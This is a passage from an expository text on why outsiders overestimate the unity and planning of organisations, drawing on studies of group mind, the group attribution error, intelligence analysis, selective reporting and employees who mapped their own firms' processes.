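Waytz and Young averaged the ratings for each group and compared the averages. People attributed more mind to the more cohesive groups, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The more mind people saw in a group, the less they saw in its average member, with a correlation of −0.60. In the second study, 18 people rated 20 different groups, and the correlation between group mind and members' minds was −0.71.

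These correlations compare groups with one another, so they do not show how one person's judgement differs from another's. Suppose Ann rates the mind of the Marine Corps at 7 and that of the average marine at 4, while Ben, a stricter rater, gives 5 and 2. For golfers as a group and the average golfer, Ann gives 3 and 7, and Ben gives 1 and 5. The averages are 6 and 3 for the Marine Corps and 2 and 6 for golfers, so the group rated as having more mind has members rated as having less. Yet Ann sees more mind than Ben does in both the Marine Corps and the average marine.

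Twenty groups is also a small sample. By the usual formula, a correlation of −0.60 across that many cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.8. The second study adds less than it seems to, because many of its groups are close substitutes for those in the first. Waytz and Young replaced the Yankees with the Boston Red Sox, McDonald's with Burger King, the Marine Corps with the Navy, and blondes with brunettes. The similar result shows that new raters judged such groups much as the first raters had, but not that the pattern holds for other kinds of group or among companies alone. Some of the correlation must come from the contrast between organisations and mere categories, and people are right to think that a category such as brunettes makes no joint plans.

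In their third study, Waytz and Young tested whether cohesion causes the difference. They asked 62 people to rate the same student clubs under different descriptions. Some participants read that everyone in the drama club came from Ypsilanti, Michigan, was in the final year, lived in the same house and had recently acted in the same national production. Others read that its members came from all over the world, belonged to every year, lived all over the city and had acted in separate casts. Across the clubs, participants rated group mind at an average of 4.48 for the close-knit versions and 3.15 for the loose ones. They rated the average member's mind at 5.43 in a close-knit club and 6.05 in a loose one.

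Because the same clubs appeared in both versions, the descriptions must have caused most of this difference. But participants still saw more mind in the average member of a close-knit club than in the club itself, so the members had become less prominent without being overlooked. The descriptions also changed several things at once. Having staged a production together is rather good evidence that people make plans together, whereas coming from Ypsilanti is poor evidence, and the study doesn't show which of the two persuaded the participants.

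In the fourth study 25 people watched two 44-second films. One showed fish of the same size swimming in coordination, and the other showed fish of different sizes swimming without coordination. Participants rated the coordinated shoal 4.72 for group mind and its average fish 2.52 for individual mind. For the other film, the ratings were 3.36 and 5.16. Here the coordinated group did score higher than its members. The films contained no words about a shared background or history, so visible cues alone can produce the effect. But there was only one film of each kind, and the two differed both in how similar the fish were in size and in how they swam.

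Samples this small can detect a large effect, especially when each person rates both kinds of group, but they measure its size poorly. Small studies that happen to find a big difference are also more likely to be published. The ratings can't be checked against correct answers, because nobody knows how much mind a drama club has. The experiments therefore show which cues raise people's judgements, but not that the judgements are too high.

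Waytz and Young offered three possible reasons for the trade-off between attributing a mind to a group and attributing minds to its members. Cohesion might affect the two judgements separately. People might have a limited amount of mind to attribute. Or they might stop looking once they have found one mind that explains what happened. The last possibility is the most relevant to organisations, because a customer who has explained two letters by what the bank wants has no reason to ask who wrote them. The four studies do not show which explanation is right.

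People can hold members responsible for a group's acts even while seeing less of a mind in each member. Participants rated the average member's responsibility for what the club did at 4.49 in close-knit clubs and 3.38 in loose ones. If people judge banks in the same way, someone who sees a bank as a single mind may blame a complaints clerk for a fee increase she had never heard of.

### Repeating the experiments

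Other researchers have found the effect on members in larger samples. Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in the crowd*, showed 84 commuters at a Boston railway station a picture of an invented sea creature, alone or with up to four identical companions. They asked how far the creature seemed to have beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. The more companions it had, the less mind the commuters saw in it.

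Having more creatures to look at could have affected how much mind the commuters saw in the target, so the researchers showed 157 other commuters five creatures every time and varied whether the target looked like its companions. On a scale from 0 to 4, people rated the target's mind at 1.47 when it belonged to the same species as the others and 1.91 when it did not. In a further experiment, 281 people saw identical creatures and attributed less mind to the target when it was near the others than when it was on the far side of the tank.

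Morewedge and colleagues also found the effect with human targets, and concluded that it depends more on perceiving someone as part of a close-knit group than on knowing that she belongs to one. That makes the result harder to apply to organisations, because people who read about a ministry in a newspaper know that it has staff but don't usually see them in a row. However, people tend to think that members of other groups are more alike than members of their own, so an outsider may still imagine the staff in a row.

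The closest replication with a company comes from Japan. In *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave 117 students descriptions of a university club and a food manufacturer. They distinguished *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, from *experience*, the capacity to feel. Students who read about a close-knit club saw more agency in the club and less in its members than students who read about a loose one. The pattern was the same for the company, but the result for its members was uncertain. If the description made no difference to how students judged the members, chance would still produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100.

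In a study by Tanibe and colleagues, students saw as much feeling in the members of close-knit groups as in the members of loose ones. The researchers suggest that people need only one agent to explain an act, but that any number of people can suffer from it. This fits the idea that observers stop looking for minds once they have an explanation, though the study did not test that idea directly.

In the close-knit company, departments cooperated and workers reported their progress at meetings, while in the loose company, departments worked independently and knew little about one another's circumstances. Shared information is one sign that an organisation is acting as one, so the students had good reason to see more agency in the close-knit company. But when a group's entitativity, the degree to which it seems to be a single entity, comes from cues that have little to do with how it decides,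 such as a uniform, a logo or a row of identical branches, people overestimate its unity.

Wording can change how much mind people see in a group even when the facts stay the same. In *The Paradox of Group Mind*, Cooley, Payne and colleagues described a firm to some participants as an accounting company made up of 15 people, and to others as 15 people who make up the accounting company. People who read the second version saw more mind in the group, about as much as other participants saw in one individual from the firm. They were probably rating the accountants' minds rather than the company's, because the second version draws attention to the 15 people. The result may therefore not contradict Waytz and Young's finding that people see more mind in a group when they see it as a unit.

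### Explaining what a group does

If people think a group acts deliberately, we would expect them to explain its acts by its reasons, as they do with a person. A *reason* here means a belief or desire that led the agent to decide, such as wanting to save money. People can instead cite something in the background that led to the reason, such as growing up poor. *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents* (Malle, 2010) describes three experiments, published in 2002, in which Matthew O'Laughlin and Bertram Malle compared the two kinds of explanation. They asked participants why an individual had done something, or why a group had done the same thing.

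In the first experiment, reasons made up 71% of the explanations for individuals and 56% of those for groups. All the groups were *aggregates*, whose members do the same thing independently, like young people who don't vote. Members of an aggregate may each have different reasons, so a shared background is often the shorter explanation. The second experiment added groups that decide and act together, such as a committee. Reasons made up 81% of the explanations for these groups, 71% for individuals and 62% for aggregates. In the third experiment, the figures were 86%, 66% and 46%.

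People explained joint action by reasons even more often than they explained one person's action that way. Malle suggested that they may see groups that act jointly as "hyperagents", more deliberate and determined than any individual. A committee's discussions are easy to picture, and a decision that has survived disagreement among members may look strong. He thought propagandists could exploit this perception, citing Hitler's 1939 claim that Poland had always secretly intended to harm Germany.

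The idea goes further than the evidence. When Cooley and colleagues asked 177 people to rate various individuals and groups on planning, self-control, memory and moral action, the groups scored about 55 out of 100 and the individuals about 65. Their groups included collections of Canadians and of babies as well as companies, so the two results don't directly conflict. People may credit a committee with plenty of reasons for a particular decision while thinking it has less self-control than one of its members. They can also explain an agent's act by reasons without thinking the agent is powerful.

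Culture affects whether people explain an event by pointing to an individual or to a group. A 1999 study by Tanya Menon and three colleagues compared American and Japanese newspaper coverage of "rogue traders", employees who had lost enormous sums for their firms through unauthorised deals. American papers wrote more about the trader, and Japanese papers more about the organisation. The researchers found a similar difference when they gave invented cases to people in the United States and Hong Kong. They argued that East Asians tend to think of groups as freer agents than individuals, whereas North Americans think of the individual as the free agent.

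This comparison suggests that people's readiness to treat an organisation as the cause of what happened is partly learned. It doesn't show which newspapers were right about the traders, since poor controls at a bank make it easier for one man to hide his losses. Nor does it mean that only East Asians overestimate how unified a group is. Jervis drew most of his examples of the mistake from Western diplomats and politicians.

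### What a firm can want and what it can feel

People speak easily of what a company wants or intends, but much less easily of what it feels. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz tested this in 2008 by asking people to rate how natural sentences about Microsoft and an invented company called Acme Corp sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. Sentences about deciding, wanting, intending and believing averaged between 5 and 7. Sentences about feelings, such as great joy or excruciating pain, averaged between 2 and 5.

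Knobe and Prinz concluded that people regard groups as able to think but not to be conscious. Their own results make this doubtful, because participants disliked the statement that the company Acme was feeling upset but accepted that it was upset about a court's ruling. It would be strange to believe that a company can be upset without feeling anything. The difference disappeared in two later studies that repeated the comparison. Malle reports that participants in both studies rated such sentences near the middle of the scale, which suggests they were unsure whether a company can have feelings.

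Another flaw in comparing a company with a person, as Sytsma and Machery objected, is that the two differ in much more than whether they are conscious. A company has no body, so a sentence about its sudden urge may sound odd merely because urges involve one. People also hear about companies' intentions far more often than about their moods, and familiar phrases sound more natural.

Malle suggested that this reluctance could lead people to picture a company as a cold, calculating agent that nothing can frighten or shame, because they readily infer its goals but seldom its worries or regrets. He did not test this. If he is right, leaving out these feelings makes an organisation look more purposeful than it is, because doubt and embarrassment often lead people inside it to change their minds.

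### Whether people mean it

All this evidence relies on what people say, and saying that a company wants something may be only a convenient way of talking about its managers. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) argue in *Thinking things and feeling things* that it usually is. They think people who hear that a group has a mental state generally take this to mean that various members have it.

Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues (2014) show in *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions to Group Agents* that talk about a group's mind isn't always shorthand for talk about its members' minds. They gave 116 people at Yale short stories in which a group and its members might differ. In one, some members of a community association love punk and hate classical music and others the reverse, so the association chooses classic rock for its event. Some participants had to say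 whether the association preferred classic rock to every other kind of music. Others had to say whether any of its members did, or whether each of them did.

In stories of this kind, people tended to agree that the group had the preference or knowledge in question, but they agreed significantly less when asked about its members. The reverse happened when the members of a society against the death penalty also formed a history society. Participants were more willing to say that the members wanted to fight the death penalty than that the history society did. If people were using a group's name only as shorthand for its members, they should have given the same answer about both.

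Participants may still have meant very little by "prefer". Some people may use the word for whatever somebody chooses, and the association chose classic rock. Participants also had full information about the disagreement. A participant who knows that half the association wanted punk and still says that it preferred classic rock is describing the result of a compromise, not overestimating the association's unity.

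Blame is a stricter test because people usually mean it literally. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) told participants about a company board that approved a profitable programme after hearing that it would harm the environment, saying it did not care about the harm. Of the participants, 97% judged that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment and the board cared just as little, only about a fifth judged the help intentional. Joshua Knobe had earlier found the same asymmetry in judgements about a single executive.

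Participants might have been blaming the individual directors, so Michael and Szigeti changed the story. In the new version, every director personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed and the board approved it. Among people who read the harmful version, 76% still judged that the board had acted intentionally. This is fairly good evidence that people can attribute an intention to a group while denying it to the members. But the story itself said that the board had decided, and it is hard to imagine how a board could do so while every director tried to prevent it, so some readers may have doubted that the directors had tried very hard.

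Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups, and while they predicted what an individual or a group would do. The regions people use to think about other people's minds were about as active for groups as for individuals. Participants were probably using similar processes for both, but the scans can't distinguish thinking about the group from picturing its members, since either would activate those regions. The similar activity also doesn't show that participants believed the group had a mind.

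In a pilot study that Malle describes, Adam Arico and colleagues asked people whether it was figuratively or literally true that some corporations want lower taxes. The average answer was 6.1 on a scale where 7 meant literally true. But people who think that only managers have wants could also call the sentence literally true, because the managers want lower taxes.

The evidence suggests that people can think about a group's goals separately from its members' goals, and sometimes do, but it isn't clear how often they do so or what sort of mind they think the group has. The tendency to overestimate a group's unity does not depend on the answers. One customer may regard "the bank wants" as a mere phrase and still expect the complaints team to know what the pricing team has done, while another may sincerely believe that the bank has a mind and still suspect that the two teams never talk to each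 other.

### Seeing a plan in events

Sometimes people see only an event and have to decide whether anybody intended it. Evelyn Rosset proposed in 2008 that they assume intention by default. She gave participants sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly chose the deliberate reading more often. Jamie Hughes and colleagues later reported evidence against such a general bias, so the safer claim is that some people lean towards intention in some conditions.

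People who more readily see events as intended are also more likely to believe in conspiracy theories, which explain events by the secret plans of a powerful group. Robert Brotherton and Christopher French found in 2015 that people who read more of these ambiguous sentences as deliberate agreed more strongly with general claims about conspiracies. In a 2016 study by Karen Douglas and colleagues, participants watched moving shapes like Heider and Simmel's. Those who thought the shapes were moving on purpose were more likely to accept conspiracy theories.

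Neither team changed people's tendency to see intention and then measured the effect on their beliefs, so people who already believe in conspiracies may have learned to look for intention, or a third factor such as education may affect both. Also, a belief that officials planned an event is only partly a belief about their unity. A conspiracy theory requires a group that shares a goal, keeps a secret and controls the result, but a person could accept one because she thinks officials are wicked, without thinking they are especially well organised.

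Long before these experiments, the philosopher Karl Popper described this way of thinking in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He called it the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He compared it to Homer's belief that the gods' quarrels decided what happened at Troy, with powerful men now in the gods' place. Popper accepted that conspiracies occur but argued that they seldom succeed, because every act has consequences that nobody wanted. A man who urgently wants to buy a house in a district doesn't want prices there to rise, but his interest in buying helps to raise them. A theorist who assumed that whoever gained from the rise had planned it would suspect the sellers.

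Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that hardly anyone holds the view Popper attacked. People who believe in one conspiracy rarely think that conspiracies explain everything, and history contains many real ones. His objection is fair, so Popper's argument doesn't justify dismissing a particular suspicion without looking at the evidence. McCone was right to suspect the Soviet leaders, but Popper's point about consequences applies to them too, because their secret plan led to a blockade that none of them had wanted.

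## Why an organisation looks more unified from outside

People outside an organisation depend on what others let them know, which is a poor sample of what goes on inside. They see decisions without the arguments that led to them, and they hear mainly from people whose job is to speak for the whole organisation. Often someone has already turned the news into a story before it reaches them. From this evidence, even an observer with no tendency to see minds in groups could overestimate how unified the organisation is.

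### What gets out of the building

When the three hospital directors vote to wait, the local reporter sees one line in the minutes. That line leaves out that Brown wanted to lease space and voted to wait only because he preferred waiting to building.

The people who took part in the arguments can easily forget that nobody else heard them. Jervis proposed, as his Hypothesis 6, that people who have spent a long time on a plan expect their message about it to be clear to others. His example comes from George Quester's work on the bombing of the Second World War. In the first eighteen months Germany, and to a lesser extent Britain, wanted to keep within certain limits on targets. Each side knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly assumed that the other side could see them too. Neither side could bomb as accurately as it thought,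 and an observer on the ground had no good way to tell a missed target from a change of policy.

Disobedience is just as hard to see from a distance. The American and German governments were both trying to settle their dispute over Samoa, but their agents there behaved provocatively, which made each government more suspicious of the other. In such cases, Jervis wrote, each side believes that the other is reading hostility into its own friendly policy.

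His Hypothesis 10 concerns spokesmen, such as the foreign offices that outsiders take to speak for whole governments. The Allied ambassadors who relied on Foreign Minister Motono in 1918 could understand him correctly and still be misled about Japan's plans for Siberia, because most of his colleagues disagreed with him and the ambassadors hadn't heard from them.

Jervis thought that America's allies in the 1960s may have overestimated its government's commitment to the MLF, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, because they dealt mostly with the American officials who strongly favoured it. In the 1930s, foreign governments asked German diplomats about Nazi policy, but the diplomats generally didn't know Hitler's plans or didn't sympathise with them. The German and Japanese governments sometimes deliberately misinformed their own ambassadors, because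 an ambassador who believes a false message delivers it more convincingly.

Jervis accepted that a foreign office often represents its government correctly. It misleads when the government is divided or the office acts without authority, and an outsider who hears only from the foreign office will have trouble recognising either situation. A company's press officer likewise says "we" whether or not the company is united.

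The filter can also make an organisation look more divided to outsiders than it is. Newspaper editors favour stories about conflict, and a director who has just lost her job may describe the boardroom as chaotic.

Distance inside an organisation can have the same effect. On 27 November 1941 officials in Washington warned General Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. They meant an attack from outside, but Short thought they meant sabotage. They also believed, wrongly, that he had received the intercepted Japanese messages that pointed to a surprise attack. Although these officials knew their own government well, they still treated it as having a single body of knowledge.

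### Why a plan makes a better story

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) examines how intelligence analysts interpret the decisions and statements that reach them. Richards Heuer spent most of his career at the CIA and wrote most of the book between 1978 and 1986 as articles for his colleagues there. Among the biases he described is a tendency to see the actions of another government, or any other group, as the intended result of central direction and planning.

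Heuer traced the bias to the kind of work analysts do. Scientists can often compare many cases, but analysts, like historians, usually have one case and must construct a story from fragments. Analysts judge the story largely by how coherent it is, and a plan connects events better than a series of accidents does.

People will find such a story even in events that are nearly random. During the Second World War, Londoners devised explanations for the pattern of German bombing, and some used them to decide where to live and when to go to a shelter. After the war, investigators found that the distribution of hits had been close to random. The Germans presumably had purposes, but these changed and the bombs often missed. Londoners had noticed the few clusters that supported their theories and ignored the many hits that didn't.

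Heuer thought analysts knew that a blunder, a badly executed order or a bargain between offices can produce a policy. But they seldom have evidence of such things when they need it. A decree appears in the next day's newspaper, while an account of the row that produced it may not appear until somebody publishes memoirs or an archive opens. An analyst with a report due on Friday can cite the decree, but she may have no source for the claim that the ministers probably muddled through.

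According to Heuer, analysts who assume a central plan expect consistent behaviour that may never occur. They also draw large conclusions from a remark by an official speaking only for himself, and overestimate how much their own government can influence the other government. When two policies conflict, they suspect deceit, because a single planner who says one thing and does another must be hiding something. The bank's customer reasoned this way about the fee increase and the apology.

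Heuer also argued that people infer what others want from the effects of those people's actions, and that they know best the effects on themselves. The bank may send out forty kinds of letter in a month, but each customer sees only the two or three they receive, all about their own account.

The book is weaker evidence for the bias than its confident tone suggests. Heuer selected findings from psychology that seemed relevant to his colleagues and explained what he thought they implied, but he did not test whether analysts overestimate the unity of governments. He relied heavily on a later book by Jervis for the bias towards central direction, so the two men's views are not independent findings. Heuer thought that most intelligence analysts were not especially prone to conspiracy theories, even though they see more hard evidence of real plots than most people do. He presumed, though, that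 the bias affected their judgements in many small ways.

### Three acts that fit the story

How observers hear about an organisation's acts can matter more than how well those acts fit a story. Suppose a columnist writes that a bank plans to get rid of its poorer customers. Her evidence is that the bank closed a branch in a poor district, raised the overdraft charge and stopped accepting cash deposits on Saturdays. A reader with no prior view starts out considering one plan and many loosely connected decisions equally likely.

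Suppose any act of the bank would fit the columnist's story with probability 0.9 if there were a plan and 0.4 if there were not. The 0.4 is well above zero because ordinary cost-cutting often falls hardest on people with little money. An act that fits is therefore 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely under a plan. If someone had picked three of the bank's acts at random and all three fitted, a reader who started at even odds would multiply them by 2.25 three times. The result is about 11.4 to 1, or a probability of about 92% that there is a plan.

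Now suppose that the columnist looked through ten acts and reported three that fitted. The reader has learned only that at least three of the ten fit. Under a plan this is almost certain. Without a plan, its probability is

1 − (0.6¹⁰ + 10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹ + 45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸) ≈ 0.83,

where the terms in brackets are the chances that none, one or two of the ten acts fit. The odds are then 1 to 0.83, and the probability of a plan is only about 55%. The three acts are the same and everything the columnist wrote about them may be true, but they have barely moved the reader from where he started.

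The figure depends heavily on the size of the pool. If the columnist had found three fitting acts among only four, it would be about 84%. Readers rarely know how many acts a writer considered. The writer may not know either, because she remembered the branch closure without searching for it and never thought about the new branch that opened in a similar district.

If the reader could see all ten acts, he could judge much better whether there was a plan. An act that doesn't fit is six times as likely without a plan as with one (0.6 against 0.1), so each misfit is strong evidence against a plan. The plan would be more likely than not only if at least seven of the ten acts fitted. If only four fitted, a typical result of loose decisions, the odds against a plan would be about 1,800 to 1.

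The calculation assumes that the acts are independent once the reader knows whether there is a plan, so that learning that one act fits does not change the probability that the next will. Real acts often share a cause. A new accounting rule might make small accounts expensive and lead three departments to cut services separately. At the extreme, if the three acts must all fit or all fail to fit, they count as a single act, and the probability of a plan is only about 69% even without selection. Reports can also share a source. Several ambassadors who sent home the same account of Japanese policy in 1918 might have seemed to confirm one another, although most of what they knew came from Motono.

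The values 0.9 and 0.4 are invented, and the second would be higher for a vaguer story. If the columnist had accused the bank only of putting its own interests first, perhaps 80% of ordinary decisions would fit, and three acts picked at random would raise the probability of a plan from 50% to only 59%. The calculation shows how much selection can matter to a reader who reasons perfectly, but not how real readers reason. With the original values, a reader who forgets that the columnist selected the three acts will treat them as a random sample and feel 92% sure of a plan.

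### Members who seem alike

Outsiders also have a poor sample of an organisation's members. In social psychology, the *outgroup homogeneity effect* is the tendency to see greater differences within one's own groups than within other groups (Yzerbyt, 1998).

In a well-known study published in 1980, George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed videos of young men making simple choices to students at two neighbouring American universities, Princeton and Rutgers. In one video, for example, a man chose whether to listen to rock or classical music during an experiment. The researchers told some viewers that the man attended their own university and others that he attended the other one. The viewers then estimated how many male students at his university would choose as he had. They generalised more from the man's choice when they thought he attended the other university.

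A person can come to see an organisation as unified without any prejudice. Suppose half the students at a university prefer rock and half prefer classical music. A visitor who meets two of them has an even chance of finding that they agree. Somebody who knows ten has a 1 in 512 chance of finding that they all agree. Most people know more members of their own groups than of other groups, so they have usually seen more of the variety in their own. A careful visitor would allow for having met only two students, but people, including trained psychologists, tend to treat small samples as if they were large.

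Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. According to *Our Robots, Our Team*, a paper on human-robot teams that draws on this earlier work, the effect has also appeared in competitive settings where people had equal information about members of both groups. Rivalry may therefore make members of another group look alike even to someone who has met many of them. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Asymmetric cognitive learning mechanisms underlying the persistence of intergroup bias*, participants attributed one outgroup member's negative behaviour, but not positive behaviour, to the other members. They generalised equally from positive and negative behaviour by members of their own group. If people judge companies in the same way, a rude letter from one department will damage the reputation of the rest more than a kind letter will improve it.

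People tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own, though this sometimes reverses. When researchers pooled the early studies, they found that the effect was small, strongest for real, lasting groups and weakest for groups that experimenters had made up. Members of small minorities tended to see their own group as more uniform. People who identify strongly with a group may do the same, especially on matters central to its identity. Members of a small union in a long strike might therefore see the union as more united than their employer.

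Members of an organisation can be similar without sharing a purpose. Students at Rutgers could all prefer rock without ever discussing it, and the university's departments could still be working against one another. The effect bears most directly on the assumption that an organisation has one goal. Someone who thinks everyone at a ministry wants the same thing has no reason to imagine them bargaining, but could still believe that they share information badly and have nobody in charge.

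Some evidence suggests that people expect less consistency from a group than from a person. *Perceiving Individuals and Groups*, by Susskind, Maurer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants formed impressions of either an individual or a group. They judged the individual's character faster, more confidently and in more extreme terms, and remembered more of the information. So a reader who learns that several members of a group did three things may not draw the conclusion she would readily draw if one person had done all three. She may be less cautious about an organisation with a name, a logo and a single spokeswoman, because it already looks like one thing.

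### Reading the voters from the vote

Outsiders who have met none of the members may infer what they want from what the organisation decided. In 1985 two psychologists, Scott Allison and David Messick, showed that people do this even when they have better information. They called the mistake the *group attribution error*. (Scott Allison is not the Graham Allison who wrote about the missile crisis.)

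In the standard experiment, all participants read that the same percentage of a group's members, for example 57%, supported a proposal. Some read that the proposal needed 50% to pass and others that it needed 67%, so it passes in one version and fails in the other. Participants then estimate how a typical member feels about the proposal. They generally think the typical member is more favourable when it has passed, although the threshold is not evidence of what the members want.

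In *Threat and the Group Attribution Error* (2001), Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues repeated the experiment with 81 students at the Catholic University of Louvain in Belgium. The students read about a local branch of the Front National, a French extreme-right party, in an invented town called Alisseau. The branch's members had voted on whether their councillors should support spending the town's surplus on night security patrols. In one version, 40% of the town supported the party, so the vote would probably affect everyone. In another, only 4% did, so the vote would probably make little difference.

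The students rated a typical member's attitude to the patrols on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were as follows.

| Party's support in the town | Proposal passed | Proposal failed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.18 | 5.34 |
| 4% | 6.12 | 5.93 |

The result of the vote changed the students' estimates a great deal when the party was strong, but when it was weak the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The students also thought the members agreed more about how to spend the money when the party was strong (5.4 out of 9) than when it was weak (4.4), although 57% had voted for the patrols in every version.

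The mistake is easy to identify because the students had been given the true level of support. A newspaper reader who learns only that a party's members "backed" the patrols has less information and is more likely to be misled. Some students might have assumed that members who lost the vote later came to support the result. That would make their estimates a little more reasonable, but it would not explain why the result mattered so much less for the weak party.

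Corneille and colleagues attributed the difference to threat. The students found the strong party much more threatening, rating it 6.78 on average against 3.03 on a nine-point scale. But the two versions also differed in how much depended on the vote, and members of a party about to influence a town's budget might have more reason to agree. The results also seem to conflict with an earlier finding by Scott Allison and colleagues that people made the error when the matter had little personal relevance and avoided it when it had a lot. Corneille and colleagues suggested that people reason more carefully when their interests are at stake and less carefully when their values are, though they called this explanation speculative. Each average in the table comes from only 16 students, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

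If threat does make a group look more united, outsiders will overestimate the unity of organisations they fear more than that of organisations they can ignore. The leaders in Jervis's cases were mostly judging states that could harm them, so people may make a smaller mistake about a harmless bank or university than those leaders made.

### Employees who mapped their own firms

All these explanations suggest that people inside an organisation should see it more accurately. Ruthanne Huising's *Moving off the Map* (2019) shows why working inside one may not be enough. She studied six teams in five American organisations, each assigned to redesign how its own organisation worked. Four were large companies, in natural resources, high technology, durable products and consumer goods, and the fifth was a medium-sized regional insurer. Of the teams' 52 members, 48 took part in the study. They had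 worked for their organisations for about 14 years on average, and more than half were managers or directors.

To prepare a redesign, each team traced everything involved in a process such as making a product or settling a claim. Its members watched colleagues at work and asked who did each task, how long it took, who received the result and what happened when somebody found an error. They then mapped the whole process. Huising observed the teams, interviewed their members and read the documents they produced.

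The maps surprised people who had helped to run these processes for years. Each had looked after one part and assumed that somebody had designed the whole and was coordinating it. One manager said she had been "assuming that somebody did this on purpose". The maps showed that no one was coordinating the parts, and that the processes had built up through local repairs, each of which had made sense to the department that made it. Another manager found that much of what was wrong on the map was his or her own work from the past ten years.

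After the projects, 25 of them returned to their earlier careers, in the same post, through a sideways move or with a promotion. The other 23 chose roles in organisational change, 13 in permanent positions and 10 in temporary or contract work. They told Huising they now thought they could do more good by redesigning the system than by managing a piece of it.

Jervis attributed the error to outsiders' unfamiliarity with how another state makes policy. Huising's managers worked inside their firms, but each knew only a department, a few neighbouring offices and the people needed to get the work done. They saw the rest of the firm through its results and official announcements, much as the bank's customer sees the bank. They learned how the parts fitted together only when they had to study them closely. A clerk of 14 years' standing may therefore know how her own office improvises and still believe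 that head office has planned everything else.

Huising relied on interviews and observation, and she can't tell from her sample how common such beliefs are. The team leaders chose high performers who tended to question things. The organisations had already decided that their operations needed redesigning, so they may have been more disorderly than most. The members' job also included looking for waste, which made them more likely to notice it. Huising had no comparison group of similar employees who did not draw maps, so she can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of months in a team committed to change. The 23 career moves are even weaker evidence, because a person may take a new job for many reasons.

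The maps also concern only part of what people mean by unity. They showed that nobody had designed or was coordinating these processes as a whole. The staff might still have shared a goal, and the chief executive might still have been able to stop any product she disliked.

Studying one government closely can also bias an analyst. Heuer described a persistent disagreement within the CIA about relations between the Soviet Union and China. When the two countries' forces clashed on their border in 1969, the specialists on the Soviet Union thought the Chinese were being provocative, while the specialists on China thought the Soviets were being arrogant and the Chinese were merely reacting. Each group knew a great deal about one government and had begun to see the other from that government's point of view. Heuer gave no figures, and the disagreement was more about motives than about unity.

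No published experiment appears to test directly whether knowing an organisation better makes people see it as less unified. Quattrone and Jones compared members with non-members, who differ in loyalty as well as knowledge, and asked about shared tastes rather than shared plans. In experiments on the group attribution error, researchers varied the result of a vote and the threat from the group, but not how well people knew the group. A company could test the question more directly by randomly assigning some new employees to map a whole process and others to spend the same months in one department. Before and after, it could ask both groups which of the company's recent acts had followed from a single plan, and compare their answers with what the decision-makers remembered. It could also ask them about a competitor that neither group had seen from the inside.

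## Why people do not apply the lesson to unfamiliar organisations

The woman who works at the bank knows that two teams wrote the two letters without consulting each other. Then her energy supplier sends her a letter raising her tariff and, in the same post, a leaflet about its new hardship fund. She may well conclude that the company timed the leaflet to soften the increase. She could still describe the muddle at the bank, but it doesn't occur to her that the supplier might work the same way.

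### Gell-Mann amnesia

Crichton (2002), in the talk *Why Speculate?*, described a similar lapse in newspaper readers. A reader who knows a subject well sees that a journalist has misunderstood it, perhaps so badly as to reverse cause and effect. She then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if the rest of the paper were more accurate. Crichton called this the Murray Gell-Mann Amnesia effect, after a physicist with whom he had once discussed it.

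The Gell-Mann amnesia effect is an anecdote, not an experimental finding. Crichton was attacking speculation in the media, and he promised, in jest, to do so without any factual support. He mentioned his own reading about show business and Gell-Mann's about physics, but gave no evidence of how many readers behave like this. He also claimed too much when he said amnesia was the only possible explanation. A reader may remember the bad physics article but think the paper has better reporters abroad, or she may have no other source on the country.

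Crichton's steps fit the bank employee fairly well. She knows her own employer, so when a customer tells her that the bank timed its apology, she sees at once where the theory goes wrong. She then forms the same kind of theory about her energy supplier, which she knows as little about as the customer knows about the bank.

But Crichton's reader is judging two articles from the same newspaper. The same editors and deadlines affect both, so a bad article on physics is some evidence against the one on foreign affairs. The bank and the energy supplier are separate organisations, and muddle at one does not cause muddle at the other. The supplier's head might be a founder who reads every leaflet. The employee may therefore be right to expect less disorder at the supplier, whereas Crichton's reader has less excuse for trusting the foreign affairs article.

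The employee encounters the same reasoning in both cases. The bank's customer inferred a plan from two letters that arrived close together, and the employee infers one from the supplier's letter and leaflet. She has already seen this inference fail at the bank. Even if the supplier is better organised than the bank, she could still apply the lesson that acts which look coordinated from outside may have separate causes. She may miss this lesson because she blames the customer's mistake on the customer, since people notice biases more readily in others than in themselves.

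Crichton thought the effect "does not operate in other arenas of life". He said people soon discount everything a habitual liar tells them, and he cited the legal doctrine that a witness who is untruthful in one part is untruthful in all. That may be true of trust in a source, but the supplier told the employee the truth about the tariff and the fund, and she added the plan herself.

### The general and the fortress

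The employee has probably learned particular facts about the bank, such as when the pricing team sets its charges and how long the lawyers take. If she sums them up, she is more likely to say "we are a mess" than "large organisations seldom coordinate their letters". The first statement is about her colleagues, and it suggests that other organisations do better, because calling something a mess implies a tidier standard.

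Psychologists use the term *transfer* for applying something learned in one case to another where it also holds. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied it with a puzzle in which a doctor must destroy a tumour in a patient's stomach with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

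Some students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Every road to it has mines that will blow up a large force but let small groups pass. The general sends small groups down all the roads at the same time, and they meet at the fortress. The story has the same solution as the puzzle but is not about medicine.

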